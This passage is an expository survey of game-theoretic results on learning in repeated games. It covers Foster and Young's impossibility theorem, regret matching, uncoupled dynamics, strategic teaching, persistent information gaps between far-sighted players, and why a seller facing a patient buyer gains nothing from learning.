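In matching pennies, for example, A and B each choose Heads or Tails. A wins if the choices match, and B wins if they don't. Each player estimates how often the other plays Heads, starting from the belief that any frequency is equally likely. After ten rounds, B has played Heads six times and A seven. Using Bayes' rule, A puts the chance that B plays Heads next at 58%, so he plays Heads for certain. B puts the chance that A plays Heads at 67%, so she plays Tails for certain. Both forecasts are wrong, and A's is far from what B is about to do. As the game goes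 on, each plays Heads for certain in some rounds and Tails for certain in others, which is a strategy the other didn't think possible.

Nachbar argues that in many games, it would not help if the players considered a wider range of strategies. Suppose a player's beliefs allow him to learn to predict any opponent from some broad set, and his own strategy belongs to a similarly broad set. For any strategy he might choose, some opponent, whom Nachbar calls an "evil twin", plays in a way that makes it a bad choice. The player would learn to predict the twin and then want to abandon his own strategy. If the sets are narrow enough to avoid this, the players have in effect coordinated their beliefs in advance, but the theory was supposed to explain how they come to coordinate them. Nachbar's result covers matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games.

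Norman replies that a player only needs to be ready for rational opponents. He uses a game in which both players earn something if their choices differ and nothing if they match. The evil twin of a player who always chooses Heads also always chooses Heads, but a rational opponent wouldn't keep doing this because he would earn nothing himself. If players only have to learn to predict play that is optimal for the person playing, the conflict disappears in many coordination games. It remains in matching pennies, where a rational opponent wants to do exactly what hurts the other player.

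### Foster and Young's impossibility theorem

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a result for games like matching pennies that holds regardless of what the players believe, how they learn or how patient they are. They replace the money at stake with prizes. If both players choose Heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both choose Tails, B buys A a milk shake. If only A chooses Heads, A buys B a cola, and if only B does, A buys B a bag of crisps. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's.

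Suppose first that both players are myopic and predict well. If A expects Tails, he will play Tails for certain. B foresees this and plays Heads, so A's prediction was wrong. The same thing happens with any pair of certain choices, because one player always wants to switch. So if both predict well, at least one must be randomising.

But a rational player randomises only if both actions are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose B values a win at 1 and a loss at −1, except that the cola she gets for winning with Tails is worth 1.02. If she thinks A will play Heads with probability q, Tails is worth 1.02q − (1 − q) to her and Heads is worth (1 − q) − q. These are equal only if q is 2/4.02, or about 0.4975. If she thinks q is 0.498, she will play Tails for certain.

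Her forecast is very unlikely to make her exactly indifferent. It can depend only on her initial beliefs and the moves so far. Ten rounds of this game can go in only about a million ways, so there are at most about a million forecasts she could be making after them. Her forecast doesn't depend on how much she likes cola, because A doesn't know that and can't act on it. Her taste for cola could be any number within some range, so the chance that it is one of the few values that would make her indifferent is zero in every round. A's chance of being indifferent is also zero. Neither of them therefore ever randomises, which means that at least one of them makes a bad prediction in every round.

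Foster and Young credit Jordan with the first argument of this kind for myopic players. Patience makes the problem harder. Patient players might follow an elaborate pattern that both can predict without either randomising, and a patient player who is indifferent is comparing whole plans instead of two prizes. The proof for patient players has four steps:

1. Suppose that both players do learn to predict. There must then be a long stretch of rounds in which both are almost certain to forecast each other accurately.
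2. Either player can get about zero on average by tossing a coin in every round, so neither expects to do much worse than that. What one wins the other roughly loses, and their forecasts are accurate, so neither can expect to do much better than zero either.
3. If A were almost certain to play Heads in one of these rounds, B would know it. She could win that round by playing Tails and then toss coins for the rest of the game, which would bring her clearly more than zero. So A can't be that predictable, and neither can B. Both must randomise throughout the stretch.
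4. A must then be indifferent between playing Heads throughout the stretch and playing Tails throughout. If the stretch is long enough, discounting makes everything after it unimportant, and the value of playing Heads rises steadily with A's liking for what Heads brings him. With his other tastes held fixed, only one level of liking can make him exactly indifferent, and the chance that he has that level is zero.

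This works only if the players' uncertainty about each other's tastes is small. Otherwise "about zero" in step 2 would be too loose to rule out B's gain in step 3. When the uncertainty is small enough, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of the forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. It is also certain that play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. For other finite games, Foster and Young let the uncertainty follow a normal distribution and prove only that this failure has some positive probability, which may be small.

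Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, says the difficulty arises because "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned". Foster and Young's result differs from Kalai and Lehrer's corollary because they treat types differently. If B's liking for cola could take only a hundred values, A would give the true value a positive probability and the corollary would apply. If it can take any value in a range, however narrow, each exact value has probability zero, and A's beliefs lack the grain of truth that the corollary requires. Real preferences probably don't come from a short list, so Foster and Young's assumption seems more natural. But their standard of prediction is also strict. A might put the chance of Heads at one half in every round, and about half of B's choices over a thousand rounds might be Heads. Foster and Young would still count this as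 a failure, because B knew each time what she was going to do.

The result also implies that A never learns from the record of play both exactly what B likes and how she makes her forecasts. If he knew both, he could work out her next move, but he can't predict her moves.

### Weaker beliefs and weaker rationality

Some replies still assume that players are rational but make weaker assumptions about their beliefs. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, looks for the exact conditions under which Bayesian updating leads to equilibrium, and Norman's proposal is another reply of this kind. These results widen the range of cases in which learning works, but they can't extend it to the games covered by Foster and Young's theorem, which holds for all beliefs.

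The other kind of reply assumes less rationality on the players' part. In *Learning In Bayesian Games By Bounded Rational Players I*, Kim and Yannelis show that myopic players who only approximately best respond can reach the equilibrium they would play with full information. *Learning in Bayesian Games by Bounded Rational Players II* extends this to far-sighted players.

In the prize game, a B who values cola at 1.02 earns 0.01 a round by playing Tails against a fair coin and nothing by playing Heads. If she tosses a coin too, she earns 0.005. If both players are willing to give up 0.005 of a prize each round, both can toss fair coins for ever and predict each other's odds correctly. So Foster and Young's theorem depends on players who won't accept even that small a loss, which hardly describes people. But a coin-tossing B behaves the same way whether she values cola at 1.02 or 0.98. Her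 play no longer depends on her exact tastes, so A can predict it but can't learn those tastes from it.

### Simple rules: regret matching

Bayesian players have to form beliefs about every strategy their opponents might use. Other theorists study how far players can get with simple rules that require no beliefs. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) propose a rule they call regret matching. For each alternative to his last action, a player calculates how much more he would have earned by playing the alternative every time he played that action. He switches to an alternative with a probability proportional to that regret, and otherwise repeats his last action.

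The commuter from the first section had a swap regret of 10 over thirty days, or 1/3 a day, for taking the bus instead of the train. The rule divides this daily regret by a fixed number that controls how readily he switches. If that divisor is 10, then after a day on the bus he switches to the train with a probability of about 3%. After a day on the train, he takes it again, provided no other option would have given him a higher payoff on the days he took the train.

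If everyone uses regret matching, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium works like a traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other. Each driver does best to obey the light if the other does. Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' signals are independent. Players who use regret matching have no such signal, but the history they all see can coordinate them in a similar way.

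The result holds because swap regret per round goes to zero for every player exactly when the frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria. Each player needs only his own payoff table and the record of play, so the rule is uncoupled, meaning it doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. However, the frequencies may keep moving within the set, and Hart and Mas-Colell say that the rule doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

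### Why uncoupled rules can miss Nash equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study a large class of uncoupled rules in which players adjust their probabilities smoothly and continuously, without random experiments, and respond only to the current state of play. They prove that none of these rules converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

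One of their proofs uses Jordan's three-player game. Each player has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player, with player 3 trying to differ from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action half the time. If one of player 3's payoffs changes from 1 to 1.1, player 3 is indifferent only when player 1 plays his first action with probability 0.524. That becomes player 1's equilibrium probability, even though his own payoffs haven't changed. The other two players' probabilities stay at one half.

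Suppose player 1 has drifted to 0.524 in the original game and the others are at one half. These positions are the equilibrium of the altered game, so a rule that converges to it must keep him at 0.524. But his rule can't depend on player 3's payoffs, so it must also keep him there in the original game, where he should move back. By the same argument, neither of the other players corrects a small drift. The equilibrium could be stable only if these self-corrections added up to a pull back toward it, but they add up to zero, so some small disturbance will grow.

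Earlier impossibility results assumed that players try to increase their payoffs in some way. Hart and Mas-Colell don't need that assumption, so the obstacle is that players don't know each other's preferences. Each player sees the others' actions, but the right adjustment depends on the reasons for them. Since uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibrium, Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a conservation law under which some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

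### Chance and a short memory

The obstacle is smaller if players can experiment at random and remember recent play. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that remembering two rounds is enough for players to reach equilibrium in every game with a pure Nash equilibrium, which is one where nobody randomises. Under the paper's rule, a player repeats his action if nobody changed actions between the last two rounds and his own was a best response to the others'. Otherwise he picks an action at random.

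In the example game, the players choose at random until some pair of actions occurs twice in a row. If the pair is Down-Right, the follower is content and repeats Right, but the leader would do better with Up, so she goes back to choosing at random. If it is Up-Left, both are content and keep playing it permanently. Each player can check whether their own action is the best reply to the other's, but neither can recognise an equilibrium alone, because that would take knowledge of everyone's payoffs. Play stops changing only when both players find that their own action is a best reply.

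One round of memory isn't enough in general. A player who is best responding can't tell whether the current actions form an equilibrium, so his rule must have him repeat his action in case they do. Hart and Mas-Colell give a game in which each player has three actions and at least one player is best responding at every pair of actions. At most one player changes his action in each round, and from most starting points they never reach the only equilibrium. With two rounds of memory, both players can keep experimenting until they see a pair of actions repeated.

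This is exhaustive search, so it is slow. If two players have ten actions each and there is one pure equilibrium, they have to play the right pair of actions out of a hundred twice in a row, which takes about 10,000 rounds on average. Where the only equilibria involve randomising, a longer memory brings the players' average frequencies of play close to an equilibrium.

The leader in the example game still doesn't learn a. Under this rule, the follower's behaviour depends only on whether he prefers Left when she plays Up and Right when she plays Down, and he has these preferences for every positive a. She can't tell a = 1/3 from a = 9, however many rounds she watches.

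### Teaching instead of learning

All these results assume that everyone follows the rule. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2021) examines whether a player would want to. Schipper's example is a market with two firms, run by Rowena and Colin. The action names below are based on his remark that the numbers come from a textbook model of competing producers. Rowena's payoff is listed first.

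| | Colin: small output | Colin: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: normal output** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Rowena: large output** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Normal output is better for Rowena whatever Colin does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose normal output, and each earns 13. Suppose Colin uses an uncoupled rule that leads to equilibrium in every game. Consider a second game in which his payoffs are the same, but Rowena's large output would earn her 17 if he chooses small output and 14 if he chooses normal output, instead of 15 and 9. She would then always choose large output, and Colin's best response would be small output. If she plays the real game as she would play the second one, his rule has the same inputs in both games and must lead him to small output. She then earns 15 instead of 13, while he earns 7 instead of 13. Schipper calls this strategic teaching.

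The example answers the question for a meta-game, in which each player chooses an algorithm for playing the whole repeated game. Schipper averages payoffs over all possible games and shows that no uncoupled rule that leads to Nash equilibrium in every game is a best response to itself. The result still holds if the rule only has to reach correlated equilibrium or only has to work in two-by-two games, and it holds with discounting if the players are patient enough. There are exceptions, such as games in which both players like the same outcome best, but in these games a player can work out what to do from her own payoffs, so she needs to learn little about the other player.

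A similar example covers equilibria in which players randomise. Suppose that in matching pennies, Rowena wins 2 instead of 1 when both choose Heads. If she plays as though the prize were still 1, she earns 0.25 a round. If she lets Colin's rule adapt to her real payoffs, he plays Heads less often and she earns only 0.2.

On average over all games with a pure equilibrium, a teacher can get at least what she would earn by committing to her best single action. That payoff can be less than the Stackelberg value defined earlier, which allows her to commit to a mixture of actions. In the example game, she can teach the follower to play Right by always playing Down. She then earns 3, which is more than the 2 she gets at Up-Left but less than the Stackelberg value of 3 + 1/(1+a).

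Schipper shows that Rowena can find out what to teach Colin by playing, without knowing his payoffs, as long as his rule looks back over a fixed number of rounds and her memory is longer. She acts for a long stretch as if she had one set of preferences, watches where he settles, and then tries another set. In the example game, Colin settles on Left if she acts as if Up were always best, and on Right if she acts as if Down were always best. Her payoff is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second, so she keeps playing Down. Rowena therefore learns something about Colin's preferences through interaction alone, and she can do this because he ignores hers.

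Schipper's conclusion applies to two players who meet repeatedly. Much of learning theory instead assumes large, anonymous populations, in which nobody gains much from influencing a particular opponent. Schipper doesn't extend his theorem to such populations, but he points to an example by the economist Glenn Ellison in which one player's teaching spreads through a population and works better in larger ones. He also cites laboratory experiments in which some people teach opponents who follow a fixed rule.

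How much a teacher can learn depends on the follower's rule. With the two-round rule, she learns only his best response to each of her actions. A follower who uses regret matching reveals more, because his regret at having played Right and the moment he starts to switch away from it both depend on a. Being taught benefits the follower when a is below 1, because he earns 1 at Down-Right instead of the a he would have earned at Up-Left.

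## The view that an information gap persists between equally far-sighted players

Because Colin follows a fixed rule and ignores Rowena's preferences, she can learn about him by teaching him. If he planned as far ahead as she does, he might prefer that she learn nothing. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this case, with two far-sighted players who differ only in what they know at the start. If one knows the game and the other doesn't, the less informed player may never close that gap in knowledge, however long they play.

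### A game of choosing algorithms

Before play begins, chance draws one stage game from a list, and the players play that game in every round. Both players know the list and the probability of each game on it. Each also gets a private signal about which game was drawn, with precision as described in the first section. The row player's signal has precision p1 and the column player's has p2, and both players know both numbers. A player whose signal has precision 1 is fully informed. If there are two equally likely games, a signal of precision 0.9 is right 95% of the time, because the signal is a random draw in the remaining 10% of cases and that draw is right half the time.

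The players then enter a meta-game like the one in Schipper's argument, in which each chooses an algorithm for the whole repeated game. The algorithm can depend on the player's signal and everything she has seen so far, and it can include experiments, threats and deception. The players move simultaneously in each round, and neither can commit to anything.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues look for pure Nash equilibria of the meta-game, meaning that each player settles on one algorithm, though that algorithm may randomise its moves. Payoffs are long-run averages per round, so gains that shrink to zero as the number of rounds T grows don't count.

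The benchmark for each player is the Stackelberg value she would have as leader, averaged over the prior. Nobody can commit in this model, but a player can repeat one strategy until the other adjusts to it, which has much the same effect as commitment.

### What a fully informed player can get

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if the row player knows the game, then for every prior there is an equilibrium in which he earns his Stackelberg value in whichever game is drawn. This holds no matter how much the column player knows.

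In this equilibrium, he plays his Stackelberg strategy for the true game in every round. She follows a no-swap-regret rule, which needs only the payoffs she has received. Since his strategy never changes, every round in which she fails to best respond adds to her regret. Her regret per round shrinks to zero, so these rounds become rare and he earns his Stackelberg value.

Neither player has a reason to switch strategies. Her best option against an unchanging strategy is to best respond in every round, and her rule comes close to that. He can't do better because a no-swap-regret rule prevents any opponent from getting more than the Stackelberg value in the long run, for reasons given in a later section.

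Since a learner has no reason to break ties in the leader's favour, the leader moves slightly away from the Stackelberg strategy. In the example game with a = 1, the leader could play p = 0.49 instead of 0.5. Right is then worth 0.51 to the follower and Left 0.49, so a learner will settle on Right. A smaller adjustment reduces the leader's payoff by less in each round, but it also gives the follower less reason to choose Right, so the follower makes more mistakes. If the follower's swap regret grows with the square root of T, the best adjustment shrinks like T^(-1/4), and the leader's total loss grows like T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, this is about 0.03 a round, ignoring constant factors.

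### Two games that look the same to one player

The second theorem is that, for some priors, no equilibrium gives the less informed player the average Stackelberg value. The proof uses two equally likely games, G1 and G2. The row player knows which game they are in and chooses A or B. The column player starts with only the prior and chooses C or D. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | C in G1 | D in G1 | C in G2 | D in G2 |
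|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 16, 1 | 16, −32 | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

Her payoffs are the same in both games, so she can learn which one she is in only from what he does.

In G1, he gets 16 from A whatever she does and never more than 2 from B, so he will play A. Her best reply is C, which gives her a Stackelberg value of 1. In G2, she would commit to D. He would then get nothing from A and 0.1 from B, so he would play B and she would get 2. Her benchmark is the average of the two values, 1.5.

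Suppose some equilibrium gave her 1.5. She can earn at most 1 in G1, where he always plays A, and at most 2 in G2, so she would have to earn the maximum in both. They would play A-C in almost every round of G1 and B-D in almost every round of G2. But he would then earn only 0.1 a round in G2, and he could do better by playing exactly as he would have in G1. She would see the same moves and receive the same payoffs as in G1, so her algorithm would make the same replies and they would settle on A-C. He would earn 1 a round instead of 0.1, so the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium.

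Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a similar argument to show that her shortfall never shrinks to zero. Its size can be calculated for these payoffs. Suppose she tries to discourage the pretence by testing him with D in a share d of the rounds when he behaves as in G1. If he really is in G1, each test lowers her payoff by 33, from 1 to −32. If he is in G2 and pretending, he earns 1 − d, so his equilibrium algorithm must earn him at least that much in G2. Each round of B-D gives him 0.9 less than A-C, so he will accept B-D in at most d/0.9 of the rounds. Each of those rounds gives her only 1 more than A-C.

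She would therefore lose 33 in G1 for every 1.1 she gained in G2. Since the two games are equally likely, her best choice is not to test him. That leaves her with 1 a round in both games, which she could also get by playing C in every round and ignoring everything he does.

This calculation depends only on what is best for the row player. It would still hold if the column player could announce her algorithm in advance and commit to it, so G1 and G2 are also hard to reconcile with the view that commitment makes learning worthwhile.

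### Partial information

Now suppose she has a signal of precision 0.9, so it is right 95% of the time. She could play D whenever he plays A but her signal points to G2. This policy would catch him in 19 out of 20 cases where the game is G2 and he pretends it is G1, and she would wrongly play D in only one true G1 out of 20.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues close this loophole by multiplying the payoffs of 16 and −32 by (1 + p*)/(1 − p*), where p* is the highest precision they want the example to cover. For a precision of 0.9, the multiplier is 19, and the payoffs become 304 and −608. A mistake in one out of 20 true G1s is then as harmful as frequent mistakes were before, and she again earns at most 1 a round in any equilibrium.

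The theorem therefore covers every precision below 1, but the game it uses depends on the precision. Across these games, her loss from playing D against A grows without limit as the precision approaches 1. The theorem doesn't show that a 95% accurate signal is worth little in a game with fixed payoffs. The paper describes the barrier as applying to any informational disadvantage, "however small", which is true only in the sense that for each disadvantage there is some game where it matters.

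### Knowing the game without being able to use it

In the equilibrium where the row player gets his Stackelberg value, he chooses A and the column player chooses C in both games, so she never learns which game she is in. By changing the games so that she does learn this, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that her ignorance is not the reason for her low payoff.

Each player gets one more action. A′ is nearly a copy of A and C′ is nearly a copy of C, with payoffs that differ by a small amount, say 0.01. These differences make the row player slightly prefer A in G1 and A′ in G2. The column player's best reply to A is C′, and her best reply to A′ is C. When he plays his Stackelberg strategy and she follows a no-swap-regret rule, they end up playing A-C′ in G1 and A′-C in G2. Because the outcomes differ, she can tell which game she is in, and her beliefs converge on the truth.

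She earns 1.01 in either game, while her benchmark is slightly above 1.5. As before, no equilibrium reaches it. If her algorithm responded to A′ with D, he would earn nothing from A′ and 0.1 from B. He would then do better to play A in G2 as well, which earns him 1 as long as she takes it as a sign of G1. He reveals which game they are in only because doing so earns him an extra 0.01 and she doesn't act on the information.

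In the terms of the first section, she identifies his preferences but fails to earn what an informed player could. More rounds wouldn't help, because she already knows everything about the game. She lacks a way to use that knowledge without giving him a reason to mislead her.

She does much better if she gets the same knowledge from outside the interaction. Suppose she receives a new signal about the game in every round, and the signals become arbitrarily accurate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium then exists in which she earns her Stackelberg value in every possible game. In each round, she plays her Stackelberg strategy for the game the signal indicates, and he follows a no-swap-regret rule. In G2 she therefore plays D in almost every round. He could still pretend to be in G1 by playing A, but that would earn him nothing, because her choice no longer depends on his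 behaviour. He learns to play B, and she earns 2.

This works in every game only if the signals become almost perfectly accurate. If their accuracy levels off below that, she again falls short of her benchmark in the games with higher stakes.

Outside information also changed the result in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, but the followers there were myopic and hid nothing. The column player has difficulty because her informant reacts to how she uses what he tells her.

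### When neither player is fully informed

The informed player in these results knows everything from the start, so he can't end up less informed than the other player. If both players begin with imperfect signals, the one with the worse signal may become the better informed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues illustrate this with another pair of equally likely games.

| | C in the first game | D in the first game | C in the second game | D in the second game |
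|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | −1, 5 | 1, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 2 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 2, 8 |

If the column player chooses C in the first round, she gets 1 or 2 in the first game and 3 or 7 in the second, so she can tell from her payoff which game they are playing. The row player can't learn this from his own payoffs because they are the same in both games. Even if he started with a signal of precision 0.9 and she had none, she knows the game after one round while he is still unsure.

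The quality of the initial signals therefore doesn't determine who will do well. For any two precisions below 1, and for either player, there is a prior under which that player misses the benchmark in every equilibrium. The proof uses G1 and G2 again. A row player who is unsure which game he is in can play A once. He gets at least 16 in G1 and at most 1 in G2, so he immediately learns which it is, while the column player learns nothing. From then on, only he is fully informed. Swapping the two players' payoffs produces a game in which he misses the benchmark instead.

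Both examples rely on a player who doesn't know their own payoffs at first. This might describe a firm entering a new market, but most people who wonder what someone else wants have a fair idea of what they want themselves. The paper doesn't work through the more familiar case, in which each player knows only their own preferences and both have something to hide.

Two-sided ignorance may be easier to overcome. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) studies very patient players who each hold information that is valuable to the other. It proves that, in equilibrium, they can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could get by acting on their initial information. Each player can offer truthful information in return for the other's. The column player in G1 and G2 has no information to offer, because the row player already knows everything about her.

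### Are the bad games typical?

The second theorem shows that bad priors exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. In the example game, the prior that makes a equally likely to be 1 or 3 isn't one of them. Here the follower is the informed player, the two move simultaneously, and the leader's benchmark is the 3.375 calculated in the first section. The following pair of algorithms reaches that benchmark.

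In the first round, the follower reveals his type by playing Right if a is 1 and Left if a is 3. The players then repeat a four-round cycle. If he indicated that a is 1, they play Down-Right three times and Up-Right once. If he indicated that a is 3, they play Up-Left once and Up-Right three times. If the follower ever departs from the cycle, the leader plays Up with probability 0.25 in every later round. If she departs from it, he plays Left from then on.

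| | Leader's average | Follower's average if a = 1 | Follower's average if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle for a = 1 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cycle for a = 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After the follower departs | Depends on his reply | At most 0.75 | At most 0.75 |

Each type of follower gets 0.75 by telling the truth and staying in the cycle, and neither can get more by lying or leaving. The leader would get at most 2 a round after leaving. The two algorithms are therefore in equilibrium, and the leader averages 3.375. She learns *a* through interaction alone, from a follower as far-sighted as she is, and on average does as well as if she had known *a* and could commit.

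The scheme works because her threat to play Up a quarter of the time limits what either type can get on his own. In G1, the column player has no threat to make, because A gives the row player 16 whatever she does. This violates Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' requirement that no player have an action that another action always matches or beats. Their impossibility proof never uses that requirement, so its conclusion still holds for G1 and G2. But the example depends on an informed player whom nobody can reward or punish, which isn't true of many real opponents.

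Albert and colleagues discuss the theorem and reply that a leader who can commit learns effectively in most randomly drawn games.

Schemes with cycles and threats belong to an older theory of repeated games in which one player has private information, pioneered by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) summarises the main results. Hart described all the equilibrium payoffs in 1985 for players who do not discount the future, and in 1994 Shalev simplified the description for games in which each player knows his own payoffs. Cripps and Thomas showed in 2003 that if the informed player is extremely patient and the uninformed one is not, equilibrium payoffs must still satisfy Shalev's conditions, but some payoffs that satisfy them are no longer attainable. Results for two equally patient players therefore may not hold when one is less patient than the other.

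### A demanding benchmark

The average Stackelberg value is a high standard for a player who can't commit, since even full knowledge doesn't guarantee it. Suppose both players know they are in G2. In one equilibrium, the column player earns 2. In another, they play A-C in 6% of rounds and B-C in the rest, and each threatens to punish the other for any departure. She earns 0.06 in that equilibrium, less than the 1 she earns in G2 in the equilibrium where she is uninformed. Knowledge gives her access to better equilibria but doesn't ensure that she gets one. The information gap in the two games is the difference between her best equilibrium with knowledge, worth 1.5 on average, and her best without it, worth 1.

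Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, ask instead how well a player can do when she doesn't know her opponent's payoffs. Their learner knows her own payoffs and has a prior over her opponent's possible payoffs, or types. She commits to an algorithm, and a far-sighted opponent who knows the algorithm then plays whatever is best for him. If she restricts herself to no-regret algorithms, a computer can find the best one in time polynomial in the number of actions and types. Without that restriction, their method is efficient only when either the game or the number of types is small.

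By this standard, the column player in G1 and G2 does nothing wrong, because she gets 1 by always playing C, and no algorithm could earn her more. This standard measures how well she copes with her ignorance, while the Stackelberg value measures how much she loses because of it. Whether interaction can replace knowledge is a question about that loss, so the Stackelberg value is the fairer test, even if no learner could pass it in these games.

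A later paper involving two of the same researchers sets an easier goal instead. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) studies how to find strategies that the leader can't improve much by making a small change. The leader's opponent is a learner who reacts to the average of past play. Earlier work had shown that approximating the full Stackelberg value against such a learner can take exponentially many rounds. Finding a local optimum takes a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the game, though exponential in the accuracy required.

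A local optimum can earn the leader much less than her best strategy. In the example game, always playing Up is a local optimum because if she played Up slightly less often, the follower would still answer with Left and she would earn less. Against a follower with a = 1, she would earn 2 when she could earn 3.5. In security games, however, the paper shows that a local optimum earns the defender as much as the best strategy overall.

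### What equilibrium in algorithms assumes

The meta-game makes an odd combination of assumptions about what the players know. In equilibrium, the column player's algorithm is a best response to the row player's, so she acts as if she knew exactly what he would do in both G1 and G2 but not which game he is in. He likewise acts as if he knew how she would react to every possible pretence. Kalai and Lehrer used the grain of truth to try to explain how two strangers could come to know this much about each other's plans, but Nachbar argued that they had not succeeded. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues themselves note that players may find it computationally hard to tell each other their algorithms or to check that two algorithms are in equilibrium.

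Many of the algorithms people use would fail the check. For example, two players who both follow no-swap-regret rules can be in equilibrium only if the stage game has a pure Nash equilibrium, which matching pennies does not. In some games, a popular no-regret rule, EXP3, isn't part of any equilibrium. A seller who faces a buyer using EXP3 can take nearly everything the buyer would gain from trading, so the buyer would do better with a rule that limits the seller to the revenue from the best fixed price.

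A row player who has not worked all this out might play B in G2, and the column player would then learn the truth and profit from it. But dropping the equilibrium assumption doesn't necessarily improve the column player's chances. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct two games in which one player's payoffs are the same and the opponent's differ. Whatever algorithm the first player chooses, some no-regret rule for the opponent leaves her short of her Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. The opponent's rule only has to happen to hide the difference in his payoffs; he doesn't need to best respond to her algorithm or even plan ahead.

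This result makes a weaker assumption about the opponent's rationality, but it covers the worst no-regret rule she might meet, not a typical one, because the opponent's rule can depend on her algorithm. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the failure to a different cause, her inability to learn the opponent's payoffs accurately. If she can estimate them well enough in a vanishing share of the rounds, she can then steer a no-regret learner to her Stackelberg value. The column player can't do this against a strategic opponent, who would change his behaviour once he saw how she would use her estimate.

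All of these theorems assume the opponent can hide information without limit. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) limits how much he can do so. In its games, the players' costs are quadratic, and both depend on a number that only the follower knows. He also knows how the leader estimates that number from past observations, so he can distort what she sees. The paper proves a lower bound on her regret that depends on how much he can distort, and shows that a simple learning rule matches it in order of magnitude if he is approximately rational. It also gives an example in which his distortions partly cancel a bias in her estimation method, leaving her with less regret than if he had behaved honestly.

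## The view that learning usually pays when one side can commit

In G1 and G2, the uninformed player could gain nothing by reacting to her opponent. The same is true of a shop that sells to one regular customer. Suppose the seller knows how likely each possible valuation is but not which one is the customer's, and both are equally patient. No strategy earns her more than charging the best single-round price in every round. Albert and colleagues call this the No Learning Theorem and trace results like it at least to a 1984 paper by David Baron and David Besanko. They argue that pricing is an anomaly, and that in most other games a leader can gain by learning if she commits in advance to how she will use what she learns.

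### Why the seller gains nothing

In their example, the buyer values the item at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. A price of 8 always sells and earns 8 a round. A price of 35 sells with probability 2/3 and earns 23⅓ a round on average. A price of 96 sells with probability 1/3 and earns 32 on average, so it is the best fixed price.

Against a far-sighted buyer, the seller does better to hold her price at 96 than to drop it to 35 after a refusal. If the buyer were myopic, a refusal would show that she will never sell at 96, and dropping the price would earn her nearly 38 a round over two rounds. But a far-sighted buyer who values the item at 96 gains nothing by paying 96, and he gains 61 by refusing once and then paying 35. If he does so, she averages only 11⅔ a round. To stop him from waiting, she has to leave him a gain of 61 over the two rounds, so she can charge him at most 131 for both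 items. Together with the 35 that the middle buyer pays in the second round, that averages 27⅔ a round, less than the 32 she earns by holding her price at 96.

No other policy does better. To prove this, for any policy the seller announces in advance, let q8, q35 and q96 be the share of rounds in which each type of buyer purchases, and let r8, r35 and r96 be that type's average payment per round.

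1. The lowest type never pays more than the items are worth to him, so r8 is at most 8 × q8.
2. The middle type could copy the lowest type's purchases. He will pay extra only for extra items, and at most 35 for each, so r35 is at most r8 + 35 × (q35 − q8).
3. By the same argument, r96 is at most r35 + 96 × (q96 − q35).

Adding these up and dividing by three shows that the seller earns at most

8 × q8 + 23⅓ × (q35 − q8) + 32 × (q96 − q35)

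a round. The numbers 8, 23⅓ and 32 are what the three fixed prices earn. A buyer with a higher value never buys less often, so none of the weights is negative, and they add up to at most 1. Every policy therefore earns at most a weighted average of what the fixed prices earn, and no average can exceed 32.

*Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) proves the theorem for any continuous distribution of values with a finite average, and for any discounting that the seller and buyer share. The proof needs equal discounting because r stands both for what the buyer gives up and for what the seller receives, and the result fails if one is more patient than the other. The paper also describes a second optimal policy, the "big deal". In a ten-round version of the example, the seller asks for 960 in the first round and charges nothing in the other nine. If the buyer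 refuses, she sets later prices so high that he gains nothing by waiting. This policy also earns 32 a round.

### Games in which learning pays

The big deal shows why Albert and colleagues' definition of effective learning has two parts. The seller treats buyers differently because of what they did in the first round, which satisfies one part. But she earns no more than she would with a fixed price, so she doesn't learn effectively.

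In this model, before the first round, the leader announces to the follower a policy that fixes her strategy after every possible sequence of his replies. The follower is far-sighted and as patient as the leader.

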